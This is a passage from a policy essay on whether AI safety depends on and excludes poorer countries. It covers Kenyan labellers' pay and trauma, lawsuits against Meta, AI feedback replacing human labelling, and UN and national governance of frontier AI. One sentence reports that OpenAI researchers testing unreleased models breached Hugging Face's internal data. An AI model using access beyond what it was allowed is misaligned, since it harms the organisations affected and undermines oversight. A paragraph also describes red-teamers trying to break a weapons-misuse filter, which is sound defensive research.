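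A junior labeller's basic salary was $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. All four workers told Perrigo that the job had mentally scarred them and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time. Three of the workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the figure was 70. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

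Sama ended the arrangement in February 2022, after it had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot. Sama said it pulled out because OpenAI's later instructions referred to illegal categories of images, while OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Workers heard from their managers that the reason was an exposé TIME had just published about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to spare staff such content, the staff answered that the work was how they provided for their families.

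The filter dealt with sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, so the case is strong evidence about the work behind an ordinary, inoffensive chatbot, but it provides little evidence about who builds the safeguards against an AI-assisted pandemic.

### Pay and health since then

There is little evidence about the wider workforce. WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* calls the shortage of figures on earnings an important research gap. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes the survey that followed, which had only 57 respondents. They volunteered, and they answered during a wave of layoffs with help from the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group that campaigns for better conditions. The results are a useful indication but cannot be taken as representative of all Kenyan data workers.

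Among respondents, 94% of women and 72% of men earned at least the minimum wage for comparable jobs, although no legal minimum wage applies to their own work. Women earned an average of about 21,850 shillings a month from their main employer or platform, and men about 26,100 (roughly $200). Only two in ten men, and no women, earned what WageIndicator calls a living tariff, a rate that covers living costs and expenses such as internet access and electricity. Women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. Six in ten respondents found the job mentally exhausting.

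Some of the worst accounts concern images. Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice-president, told AFP (2025) that labellers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them, without any mental health support. In 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*, the association's secretary general describes insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after months in the industry. The largest set of diagnoses covers 144 Facebook moderators. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the head of mental health services at a Nairobi hospital had examined them and found severe or extremely severe PTSD symptoms in 81%. All 144 were suing Meta and there was no comparison group, so the figure does not give a rate for moderators in general, and it applies even less to people who label harmless images, but it does make the injuries hard to dismiss as a few isolated cases.

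Job insecurity is a separate problem from disturbing content. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) reports former moderators' accounts of months "on the bench", when an employer stops paying people but expects them to stay available. Software scored their speed and accuracy, and the scores affected bonuses and contract renewals. In February 2026 Sama workers told Swedish newspapers that they had been labelling intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people undressing and using the toilet. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama within two months, and that Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama disputed.

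### Are these jobs better than the alternatives?

Defenders of outsourcing argue that the work pays more than most young people in Nairobi could earn elsewhere, and that the critics would take that work away. The workers partly agree. They objected when Sama ended the OpenAI project, and those who spoke to AlgorithmWatch wanted to keep the jobs but be treated better. Most of WageIndicator's respondents earned at least the minimum for similar work, which suggests that data work isn't unusually low-paid by Kenyan standards.

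However, the comparison is less favourable than it looks. Perrigo gives the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist at the time as $1.52 an hour, more than a junior labeller on the OpenAI project took home. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the labeller's is after tax and minimum wages are normally stated before tax. But the labellers also had to read about child abuse, and a sensible comparison would adjust their pay downward for the risk of illness and the unpaid months between projects.

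Even a job that is better than every local alternative can be exploitative. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called this mutually advantageous exploitation, in which both sides gain from a deal but one uses the other's lack of options to keep an unfair share. A worker's willingness to accept $1.32 an hour shows that the alternatives are worse, not that OpenAI couldn't have afforded more. Judging by the arithmetic above, it easily could have. Karya, an Indian non-profit that collects speech and text for AI companies, was paying at least $5 an hour in 2023, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, so higher pay is commercially possible on at least some projects.

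The defenders' best point is that employers may leave if a single country demands more. *Kenya*, an account by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates corporations, says that Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana after Kenyan workers sued. Kenya's president, William Ruto, said in December 2024 that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. A Kenyan minimum wage for labelling could therefore eliminate jobs in Kenya without raising anyone's pay. But workers can't bargain because employers can leave, so the same fact supports a common standard across countries.

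### Kenya's courts and parliament

The Kenyan lawsuits are mainly about Facebook, although reports often present them as cases about AI. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay and union-busting. In March 2023, more than 180 moderators sued over their dismissal. A third case concerns Facebook's alleged role in ethnic violence in Ethiopia, not employment (Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*).

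Meta argued in each case that Kenyan courts had no power over a company based abroad, and lost. One judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed content in its software. The Court of Appeal let both employment cases proceed in September 2024. The moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director and several Sama witnesses to appear for cross-examination (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, though the first suit is more than four years old. In November, The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, was still calling for compensation, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

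The "true employer" finding matters most for AI because developers also buy labelling through contractors and often decide how workers do it. If the finding is upheld at trial, a Kenyan labeller might be able to sue an American AI company directly. According to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*, opponents of such a precedent warn it would drive away foreign firms and jobs.

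The Kenyan government seems to share that worry. Its Business Laws (Amendment) Bill would make the outsourcing firm responsible for employees' claims and bar it from arguing that someone else benefited from their work. SOMO concludes that workers could then sue Sama but not Meta. Ruto told an audience that included a Sama representative that nobody would take the firm to court again. Meta has denied lobbying for the bill. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the majority leader in the National Assembly says the bill extends rights because it would recognise remote and outsourced workers as employees. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the bill would give workers a clearer employer while protecting the company with the most money.

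According to Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (2026), the High Court dismissed as premature a petition by 36 digital workers against the bill in June 2026, and the bill was at its second reading in July. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, blames governments as well as companies. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she argues that states in the Global South give away an abundant, educated workforce without fighting to protect it.

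Organising has won workers some smaller gains. More than 150 moderators for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in May 2023, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* reports that a Kenyan court has since ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. The Data Labelers Association, which had 1,100 members by June 2026, has drafted a code of conduct for employers that covers pay, sick leave and maternity leave. CloudFactory, one of the larger employers, now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects.

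### Experts and AI feedback

As models have improved, developers have needed fewer people to spot insults and more to check proofs or diagnoses. Mercor, an American company that recruits experts to train AI, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. That is over 40 times what the senior labellers on the OpenAI project took home. In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would increase its number of specialists tenfold. Some experts live in poorer countries, but the change favours people with expensive educations and professional experience.

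Developers have also replaced a good deal of human feedback with feedback from AI. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a list of written principles. The model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. Next, a model chose the less harmful of two answers, and the researchers used these choices instead of human judgements of harmfulness to train the reward model. People still judged which answers were more helpful.

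AI feedback can work better than the human feedback it replaces. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, evaluators rated 88% of the answers from the AI-trained model harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human preferences. OpenAI went further in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), teaching models the text of its safety rules and training them to reason about those rules, without human-written answers.

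*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, is the closest comparison with the Kenyan project because it also describes a filter on a chatbot's inputs and outputs, in this case to block help with chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wrote rules about what to allow and forbid, and language models generated the training examples. Then 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype for cash prizes. A later version cut the success rate of attacks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. This safeguard against catastrophic misuse therefore needed hardly any of the labour that the Kenyan filter had required.

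The earlier human labelling still has an indirect effect, because the models that now give feedback learned much of their judgement from people. Kenyans also continue to work on frontier systems, and one labeller in WageIndicator's account has prompted the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. But the claim that AI safety *depends* on cheap labour in poorer countries gets weaker each year. AI feedback spares people from reading about torture but also removes the wages they earned by doing so. The workers' bargaining power is shrinking, though their claim to compensation for past injuries is unaffected.

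### Where the training data comes from

Frontier developers do not publish a breakdown of their training data by country, so estimates have to rely on the languages in the data and on public datasets. About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. Meta said in 2024 that just over 5% of Llama 3's training data was in languages other than English, and that it covered more than 30 of them. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, more than 40% of pages are in English and roughly 0.2% are in Hindi, although Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of AI data, audited nearly 4,000 public datasets in 2024 and found that more than 90% came from Europe and North America and fewer than 4% from Africa.

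These figures somewhat understate the contribution of poorer countries, because Indians, Nigerians and Filipinos write a great deal of English online, and a European university can compile a dataset of African speech. But the understatement would have to be enormous for frontier models to rest mainly on data from poorer countries. Most of the problem is better described as these countries' absence from the data, which was Okolo and Raji's complaint.

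African Business' *Building AI on African terms* argues that Africa's real danger is "subordinate incorporation", in which the continent supplies labour, data and customers while foreign firms keep the profitable parts of the industry. It rejects the idea that Africa must choose between extraction and absence from the industry. The argument is convincing for labour and customers. On data, the article's more useful point is that records have little value without the computing power and skills to process them, so storing them in a Nairobi data centre run by a foreign company would change little.

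Even if few Kenyan books are used to train AI models, a Kenyan novelist whose book a company copied has the same complaint as a British novelist. But they often differ in whether they get paid afterwards. Publishers such as News Corp and Axel Springer have sold licences to OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, but the settlement covered only works registered with the US Copyright Office. That rule excluded many European authors and must have excluded nearly everyone published only in Africa or South Asia. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any lawfully accessed work but requiring them to pay royalties.

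### Free chatbots

Conversations with chatbots are another source of data, and the charge of extraction is more plausible here. In 2025 several companies gave Indians free access to paid versions of their products. Perplexity offered a free year to the 360 million customers of the telecoms company Airtel. Google offered 18 free months of its Gemini Pro plan, worth 35,100 rupees (about $400), through Airtel's rival Jio. In November OpenAI made ChatGPT Go, its 399-rupee-a-month plan, free for a year to Indians who signed up.

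OpenAI's terms for individual users allow it to train models on their conversations unless they opt out, whereas business customers are opted out by default. Google's privacy notice for Gemini allows it to use chats to improve its AI, and human reviewers read some of them. Google may keep the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Perplexity also lets users turn training off. Most people never change default settings, and a first-time user in a hurry is unlikely to look for them.

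But a free user in Ohio accepts much the same terms, so the companies aren't imposing worse rules on India. They also have a commercial reason to offer free plans that is unrelated to training, which is to win customers in a huge market before their rivals do, and users get a valuable service. India differs because its users can supply millions of conversations in Hindi, Tamil or a mixture of Hindi and English, which are scarce on the web. A company that obtains them can improve its product in ways that an Indian start-up can't match. The companies don't disclose how many of these chats they use, so outsiders can't tell how much the free plans have contributed to any model. If they contribute a lot, the claim that AI models depend on data from poorer countries will become truer at the same time as the models become more useful to Indians.

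### Should safety rules cover data workers?

None of the main catastrophic-risk institutions, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sets standards for data workers' pay or health. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes a contractor's labeller in Nairobi. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content but does not cover annotators' pay. AI safety institutes have no power to inspect workplaces. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review supported by some 30 governments, discusses "ghost work" in poorer countries but sets no rules.

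One argument for changing this is moral. If a company injures people to make a product harmless to its customers, it has moved some of the harm to people with less power to complain, and it is odd to call that safety. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that assesses employers, argues that without global standards, AI supply chains secure returns for companies while exposing workers to risk.

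A more practical argument is that bad working conditions produce bad safeguards. One of the Kenyan labellers asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which a rape victim begins to respond counted as sexual violence, and Perrigo found no record of an answer. An Ethiopian moderator told AlgorithmWatch that ambiguous posts about the war in his home region lowered his scores and his bonus. Workers under such pressure have a reason to guess. The mechanism is plausible, but these are anecdotes, and measuring how much accuracy suffers would require an experiment comparing labels from well-treated and badly treated workers. If AI-generated labels prove better than those from either group, the practical argument will weaken, leaving only the moral one.

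Those who prefer labour law can point out that a court, unlike an evaluator of biological weapons risk, can award back pay and order medical care. Low wages and trauma also affect people who moderate Facebook or label footage for vacuum cleaners, and a rule that protected only workers on frontier models would miss most of the people affected. Safety frameworks could also lose focus if they had to cover every wrong connected with AI. But labour law has a weak record so far. Kenya has no law on data annotation, the moderators have waited years for a trial, and parliament may still shield the companies that buy the work.

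Labour law is still the better way to address pay and injury, provided that it covers the client as well as the contractor. Supply-chain laws could help by making large companies answer for abuses at their suppliers, although the European Union has narrowed its own directive to cover only the very largest firms. What workers know is also relevant to safety rules, though in a more limited way, because labellers may be the first to see that a filter misses something or that a product records what it shouldn't. The Data Labelers Association says that strict non-disclosure agreements keep them quiet. Meta's decision to drop Sama left 1,108 people without jobs after some of them had spoken up. Whatever Meta's reasons, that may deter other labellers from reporting faults.

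## Who decides how catastrophic AI risk is governed, and who is bound by the rules?

The rules claim is that rich countries and their companies write the rules and poorer countries have to live with the consequences. California's frontier AI law does affect Kenyans, because it affects the safety of the models they use, but they don't have to obey it. The difference matters because there are two common views about who deserves a say in a rule: the people it coerces, or everyone whose interests it seriously affects. The binding rules on catastrophic risk coerce developers of frontier AI, nearly all of whom are in rich countries or China, so a critic who wants a say for Kenya or Pakistan mostly has to rely on the second view.

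### Seats and powers

Of the institutions that deal with catastrophic risk, only the American states and the European Union can penalise anyone for breaking a rule.

| Institution | Who takes part | Who decides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| International testing network | nine countries and the EU; Kenya is the only African member | the members, by agreement | nobody |
| Company safety frameworks | the company, sometimes with outside advisers | its executives and board | the company, which can rewrite the framework |
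| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | legislators in California and New York | the two states, whose attorneys general can sue | developers of frontier models |
| EU AI Act | the EU's member states and Parliament | the European Commission, for the largest models | any developer offering such a model in the EU |
| Summits, Bletchley to New Delhi | governments and companies the host invites | each participant, for itself | nobody |
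| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, eight of them from African countries | the experts, on findings only | nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue | any UN member, plus companies and civil society | nobody; the co-chairs write a summary | nobody |

In July 2026, AISI listed nine countries and the European Union as members of the testing network, though sources disagree about its size. India has its own AI safety institute but isn't a member, and no Latin American country belongs. Norway and Switzerland aren't members either, so wealth alone doesn't explain membership. The members have a combined population of about 1.2 billion, roughly a seventh of the world's total.

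Members with more staff have more influence over what the network writes. NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus from the network's San Diego meeting reflected much of CAISI's existing work, and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network. The guidance document that the network completed the following summer builds most notably on a NIST publication about benchmark tests. Kenyan officials can object to such a draft, but objecting achieves little unless they can write a better one, which requires people who have evaluated frontier models. Membership still has some value for Kenya. In the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript of the safety session in Geneva, an Australian researcher described a joint exercise in which members used the same method to test models in different languages. She thought it had produced richer evidence than any one country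 could have gathered.

Under a company safety framework, the company sets the rules that bind it. At the Seoul summit, developers agreed to state what level of risk they would find intolerable, and to set it with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. For most of the leading developers, that government is the United States. Companies can also revise these frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion in which participants complained that outsiders see little of how companies manage risk beyond the documents they publish. One participant found this more alarming because OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models had recently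 breached internal data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

People outside California and New York could not vote for the legislators who wrote SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the laws protect them too. Neither law's definition of catastrophe restricts where the victims live, so 51 deaths in Mombasa from an AI-assisted attack would count under SB 53 just as 51 deaths in Oakland would. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the harm has to come from a single incident. A thousand separate deaths in a thousand clinics would not count, even if the same model contributed to all of them.

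The EU's rules show that a government can bind developers based in other countries. American companies accept the AI Act because they want to sell to 450 million fairly rich people. Kenya could pass a similar law, and its courts have already asserted power over Meta, but a company that disliked Kenyan law would lose little by leaving. The EU's advantage therefore comes more from its market than from any special legal authority. American state laws and international rules are also becoming more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks, so countries that had no part in forming it may find it settled before they legislate.

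The summits included a fairly broad group of countries from the start. Twenty-eight governments and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called AI's risks "inherently international in nature", according to Computer Weekly. The African signatories were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026) credits the New Delhi summit with showing how developing countries' priorities can enter global discussions of AI. But by then the summits had largely moved on from catastrophic risk. CSIS describes a shift in international meetings from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. Poorer countries therefore gained influence over the agenda as catastrophic risk was dropping off it. It would be unfair to blame them for the shift, since the US government wanted much the same change.

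### The United Nations

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

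The panel is much more representative than the testing network. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists eight people from African countries, a fifth of the total and close to Africa's share of the world's population. The United States and China have two each. Membership matches population less closely elsewhere, since India and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, have one member each. But the panel has no authority over any developer, and its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

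Tanner and colleagues say that all 193 UN members took part in the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries. Either figure is a large improvement on a network of ten. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), from a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, calls the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum for cooperation on AI. Despite the open invitation, Geetha Raju of the Centre for Responsible AI, at an Indian institute of technology, could not attend because she could not get a visa at short notice. A colleague spoke in her place and told the session why.

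Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) explained before the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met that the Dialogue is not a regulatory body. The meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs, which does not require developers to do anything differently. The co-chairs observed four areas where views were starting to converge. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can govern AI.

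### What delegates asked for in Geneva

Pakistan's delegate objected that most of the world has no voice in the national safety institutes and frameworks through which a few states and firms set the standards. The delegate wanted the United Nations to develop safety norms instead, with all countries participating as equals. The speech also addressed the session's official subject, interoperability, which means making different countries' rules compatible. Pakistan supports it, but not as a way to make rules set by a few binding on everyone else.

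Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described how that could happen without anyone forcing a rule on Pakistan. Governments with little regulatory capacity may have to align with dominant frameworks that do not suit them, or risk losing trade, investment and data flows. This worry is realistic for ordinary AI products, such as medical software that an exporter wants to sell in Europe, but less so for frontier AI. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and hardly any developers in poorer countries, China aside, train on that scale.

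The delegate's point about verification is stronger. "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess," the delegate said, and the ability to test AI systems remains in the countries where companies build them. Pakistan therefore has to accept safety assurances it can't check.

Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the session, said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. She said the United States also had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. She argued that countries with this capacity have more influence over which risks people measure and which institutions count as competent to certify safety. She added that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions.

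As a modest remedy, Costa Rica wants countries to agree on terminology, risk classifications and incident reports before the next Dialogue, and to work towards recognising one another's tests. Countries could phase this in as their institutions allow. The proposal would make evidence easier to share but would not change who decides whether to release a model.

South Africa's delegate was more conciliatory than Pakistan's, and evidently found the existing rules useful while objecting to which countries had written them. The delegate said that the EU AI Act and the principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had been critical in establishing a shared baseline, and warned that the legitimate pursuit of digital sovereignty could produce regulatory silos. The delegate also wanted better coordinated and more inclusive governance and, in Orembo's account, demanded frameworks that reflect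 the realities of developing countries.

The sharpest language came from outside government, in a joint statement that the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued before the meeting. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) describes them as coalitions of 45 and 26 civil society organisations. In the full text, available in CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the coalitions argue that AI has consolidated "neocolonial structures of development" and that the emerging order lacks legitimacy. They say American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South provide labour, minerals, land and water. They want a moratorium on selling AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as spyware and social scoring, and a binding treaty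 on multinational companies. They also want computing power to be publicly owned and communities to control their own data.

The statement doesn't address AI-assisted pandemics or loss of control, but two of its principles fit catastrophic risk well. The first, precaution, is usually read as requiring whoever creates a serious danger to show that it is tolerable. The second, "common but differentiated responsibilities", comes from climate treaties and means that every country shares the problem, but those that did most to cause it and are most able to act must do the most. In frontier AI, that would put the heaviest duties on American and Chinese developers and almost none on Kenya. SB 53 and the EU's rules already distribute duties roughly this way, at least for American developers. The coalitions therefore have reason to like much of what these laws require, even though they reject the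 process that produced them.

### Plans to slow the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might gain from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to let somebody else set the pace, but it doesn't show that the current pace is safe.

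Amodei (2026) partly meets the objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by calling for legislation. The essay proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei writes that AI's risks depend on its builders' choices and on "the societies that govern it", which for Anthropic and its main competitors means American society.

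On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different approach. They want labs to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Most people would agree, but this scheme would mainly leave control with the people who run the labs.

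The three bills in Congress, none of which is law yet, would give the final decision to the federal government. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest about release, requiring developers of advanced models to get approval first. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its first version had sponsors from both parties in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

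None of these measures gives other countries a formal role in the decision. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to recognising outsiders, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But a claimant in Lagos would presumably have to persuade an American court to hear the case, and would get compensation only after the harm.

Yet people in poorer countries could lose a lot if AI development moves too slowly or too quickly. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, nearly all of them in Africa. If AI were on course to end malaria, and a 90-day wait delayed that by the full 90 days, about 150,000 more people would die. This is an extreme upper bound, because the wait would apply only to building the next model, laboratories could keep using the current one, and vaccines would still need trials. But an African government might reasonably weigh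 a delay differently from an American one, since malaria kills few Americans. It might also want a longer wait, if its hospitals would be the first to collapse in a pandemic. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei's September call drew mixed reactions from policymakers around the world.

### Whom do the rules restrain?

Defenders of these institutions can reasonably answer the charge of colonialism by pointing out that colonial law restrained the colonised. Under British rule, African men in Kenya had to carry the *kipande*, a pass that recorded their employment and helped employers and police stop them from leaving a job. SB 53 imposes duties on some of the world's richest companies, not on Kenyans, who get some of the protection without bearing much of the cost.

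However, colonial powers sometimes restrained their own companies. In 1773 the British Parliament passed the Regulating Act, which forbade East India Company officials in India to trade on their own account or accept presents. The Act was partly for the benefit of Indians, but they had no say in it. The arrangement was colonial because the Company continued to govern Bengal. No AI company governs a territory, so the comparison is limited, but it does show that rules can protect people without giving them a say.

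The defenders' reply works best for pre-release testing, because Kenyans also benefit when CAISI finds a dangerous capability and the developer fixes it. A Kenyan official might have asked for more tests in Swahili, but it is hard to think what else they would have wanted CAISI to do differently. But secrecy is a drawback. Tanner and colleagues explain that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Other governments may therefore not learn which models have raised concern in Washington.

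The reply also holds for incident reporting, with a larger qualification. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. This doesn't harm poorer countries, but it helps them only if somebody passes the information on. California's yearly anonymised summary will be far too slow to help a hospital in Lagos during an attack. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said in Geneva that when AI fails in one country, regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way to learn of it before the same thing happens to them. Some details should stay secret, but a warning that a model has a serious flaw can usually omit them. Canada's AI safety institute, in work that AISI describes, argues for maximum transparency but would withhold methods of defeating safeguards and sensitive data on weapons.

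The reply is weakest on thresholds for acceptable risk, because a threshold permits any risk below it. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they set their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but it lets them choose the level. When a company judges a model's remaining risk tolerable and releases it, the company accepts that risk for everyone a disaster could reach. If a pandemic struck the world's population evenly, about 24 in 25 victims would be outside the United States.

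Other countries also can't opt out. Kenya can ban a bad credit-scoring system, but banning a model won't protect it from a pandemic if someone in Ohio used that model to help make the pathogen. Most of the critics' examples concern deployment risk, which a government has some chance of protecting its people from. Their case for a voice is stronger for model risk, because one decision applies to everybody. Companies set the thresholds for now, so Americans have little more control over them than Kenyans do, but Americans can elect people who will change that.

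The philosopher Robert Goodin observed that the principle of giving everyone affected a say, taken seriously, would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. American interest rates affect Kenyans too, and few people think that Kenya should vote on them. But a say can be much weaker than a vote, such as a right to be consulted. Under the Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental assessment, a government that plans a nuclear power station must notify and consult other member countries that the project could seriously harm, though it can still build the station afterwards. No comparable duty exists for frontier AI, where the possible harm is larger and could reach every country.

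### Legitimacy and effectiveness

A rule can lose legitimacy when people it seriously affects have no reasonable way to influence it. It is ineffective if it fails to reduce the risk. Critics often move from the first complaint to the second. For example, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, the other co-chair of the Geneva session, said that a safety standard set by a few is neither accountable nor safe. Her point about accountability is fair, but a few people can write a good test for nerve agents. One way to separate the two complaints is to ask whether giving Pakistan a seat in an institution would make any model safer.

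In most cases today, including poorer countries would make little difference to how well the rules work. Whether American pre-release testing works depends on the skill of the evaluators and the cooperation of a few companies. China's absence does the most damage to the testing network's effectiveness, since China produced about a third of the notable models in the Costa Rican minister's figures. Its absence has more to do with rivalry with the United States than with the exclusion of poorer countries.

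The two problems combine when a rule depends on help from countries that were excluded from writing it. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization, because companies abroad were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not expect to afford. This made it harder for the whole world to track a possible pandemic. Governments took until 2011 to agree on a framework that linked sharing samples to sharing vaccines. Something similar could happen in AI if rich countries asked poorer ones to report incidents, police data centres or keep dangerous models off local servers without giving them a part in writing the rules.

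Aviation is a more encouraging precedent. The director-general of the EU's data protection authority told the Geneva session that flying is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York. The comparison may help the critics more than the speaker intended, because governments agree those rules through a UN agency that nearly every country belongs to, including Afghanistan. Countries without frontier developers can also gain influence by doing good work. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* cites the *Singapore Consensus*, a set of priorities for AI safety research, as an example.

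But wider membership can also make an institution less effective. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, so a body in which every government has an equal voice might spend little time on catastrophic risk. It might also lose the United States, whose companies it would most need to restrain. The US government voted against the scientific panel and sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue to talk about adoption and growth. According to Tanner and colleagues, the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

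## Do AI safety institutes overlook the harms that poorer countries report?

AI safety institutes overlook most of the harms that researchers in poorer countries report, and their international testing network could still test for the wrong things even if every country had a seat in it. Many of the reported harms come from fairly ordinary software, such as a program that ranks families for a visit from social workers, which governments did not create the institutes to examine. Whether that is a failing depends partly on who else checks the software, and in many poorer countries hardly anyone does.

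### A correct test and a wrong translation

Orembo argues that international safety work concentrates on model risk, whereas many of the harms Africans experience are deployment risks. Besides credit scoring, the examples are a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. Orembo calls these risks existential because of their "slow violence", meaning harm that builds up without any event dramatic enough to make the news. Calling them existential is a stretch, since losing benefits may ruin a family without endangering humanity. But the argument doesn't depend on that word, because an official can take both kinds of risk seriously and still ask why the institutes test for only one.

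Mistranslation is a real problem for speakers of Tigrinya, who number 7 to 9 million in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), machine translation into Tigrinya has rendered smallpox as syphilis and gonorrhoea as diabetes. Patients have also been told, through machine translation, that they had received intravenous insecticides, when the original said antibiotics.

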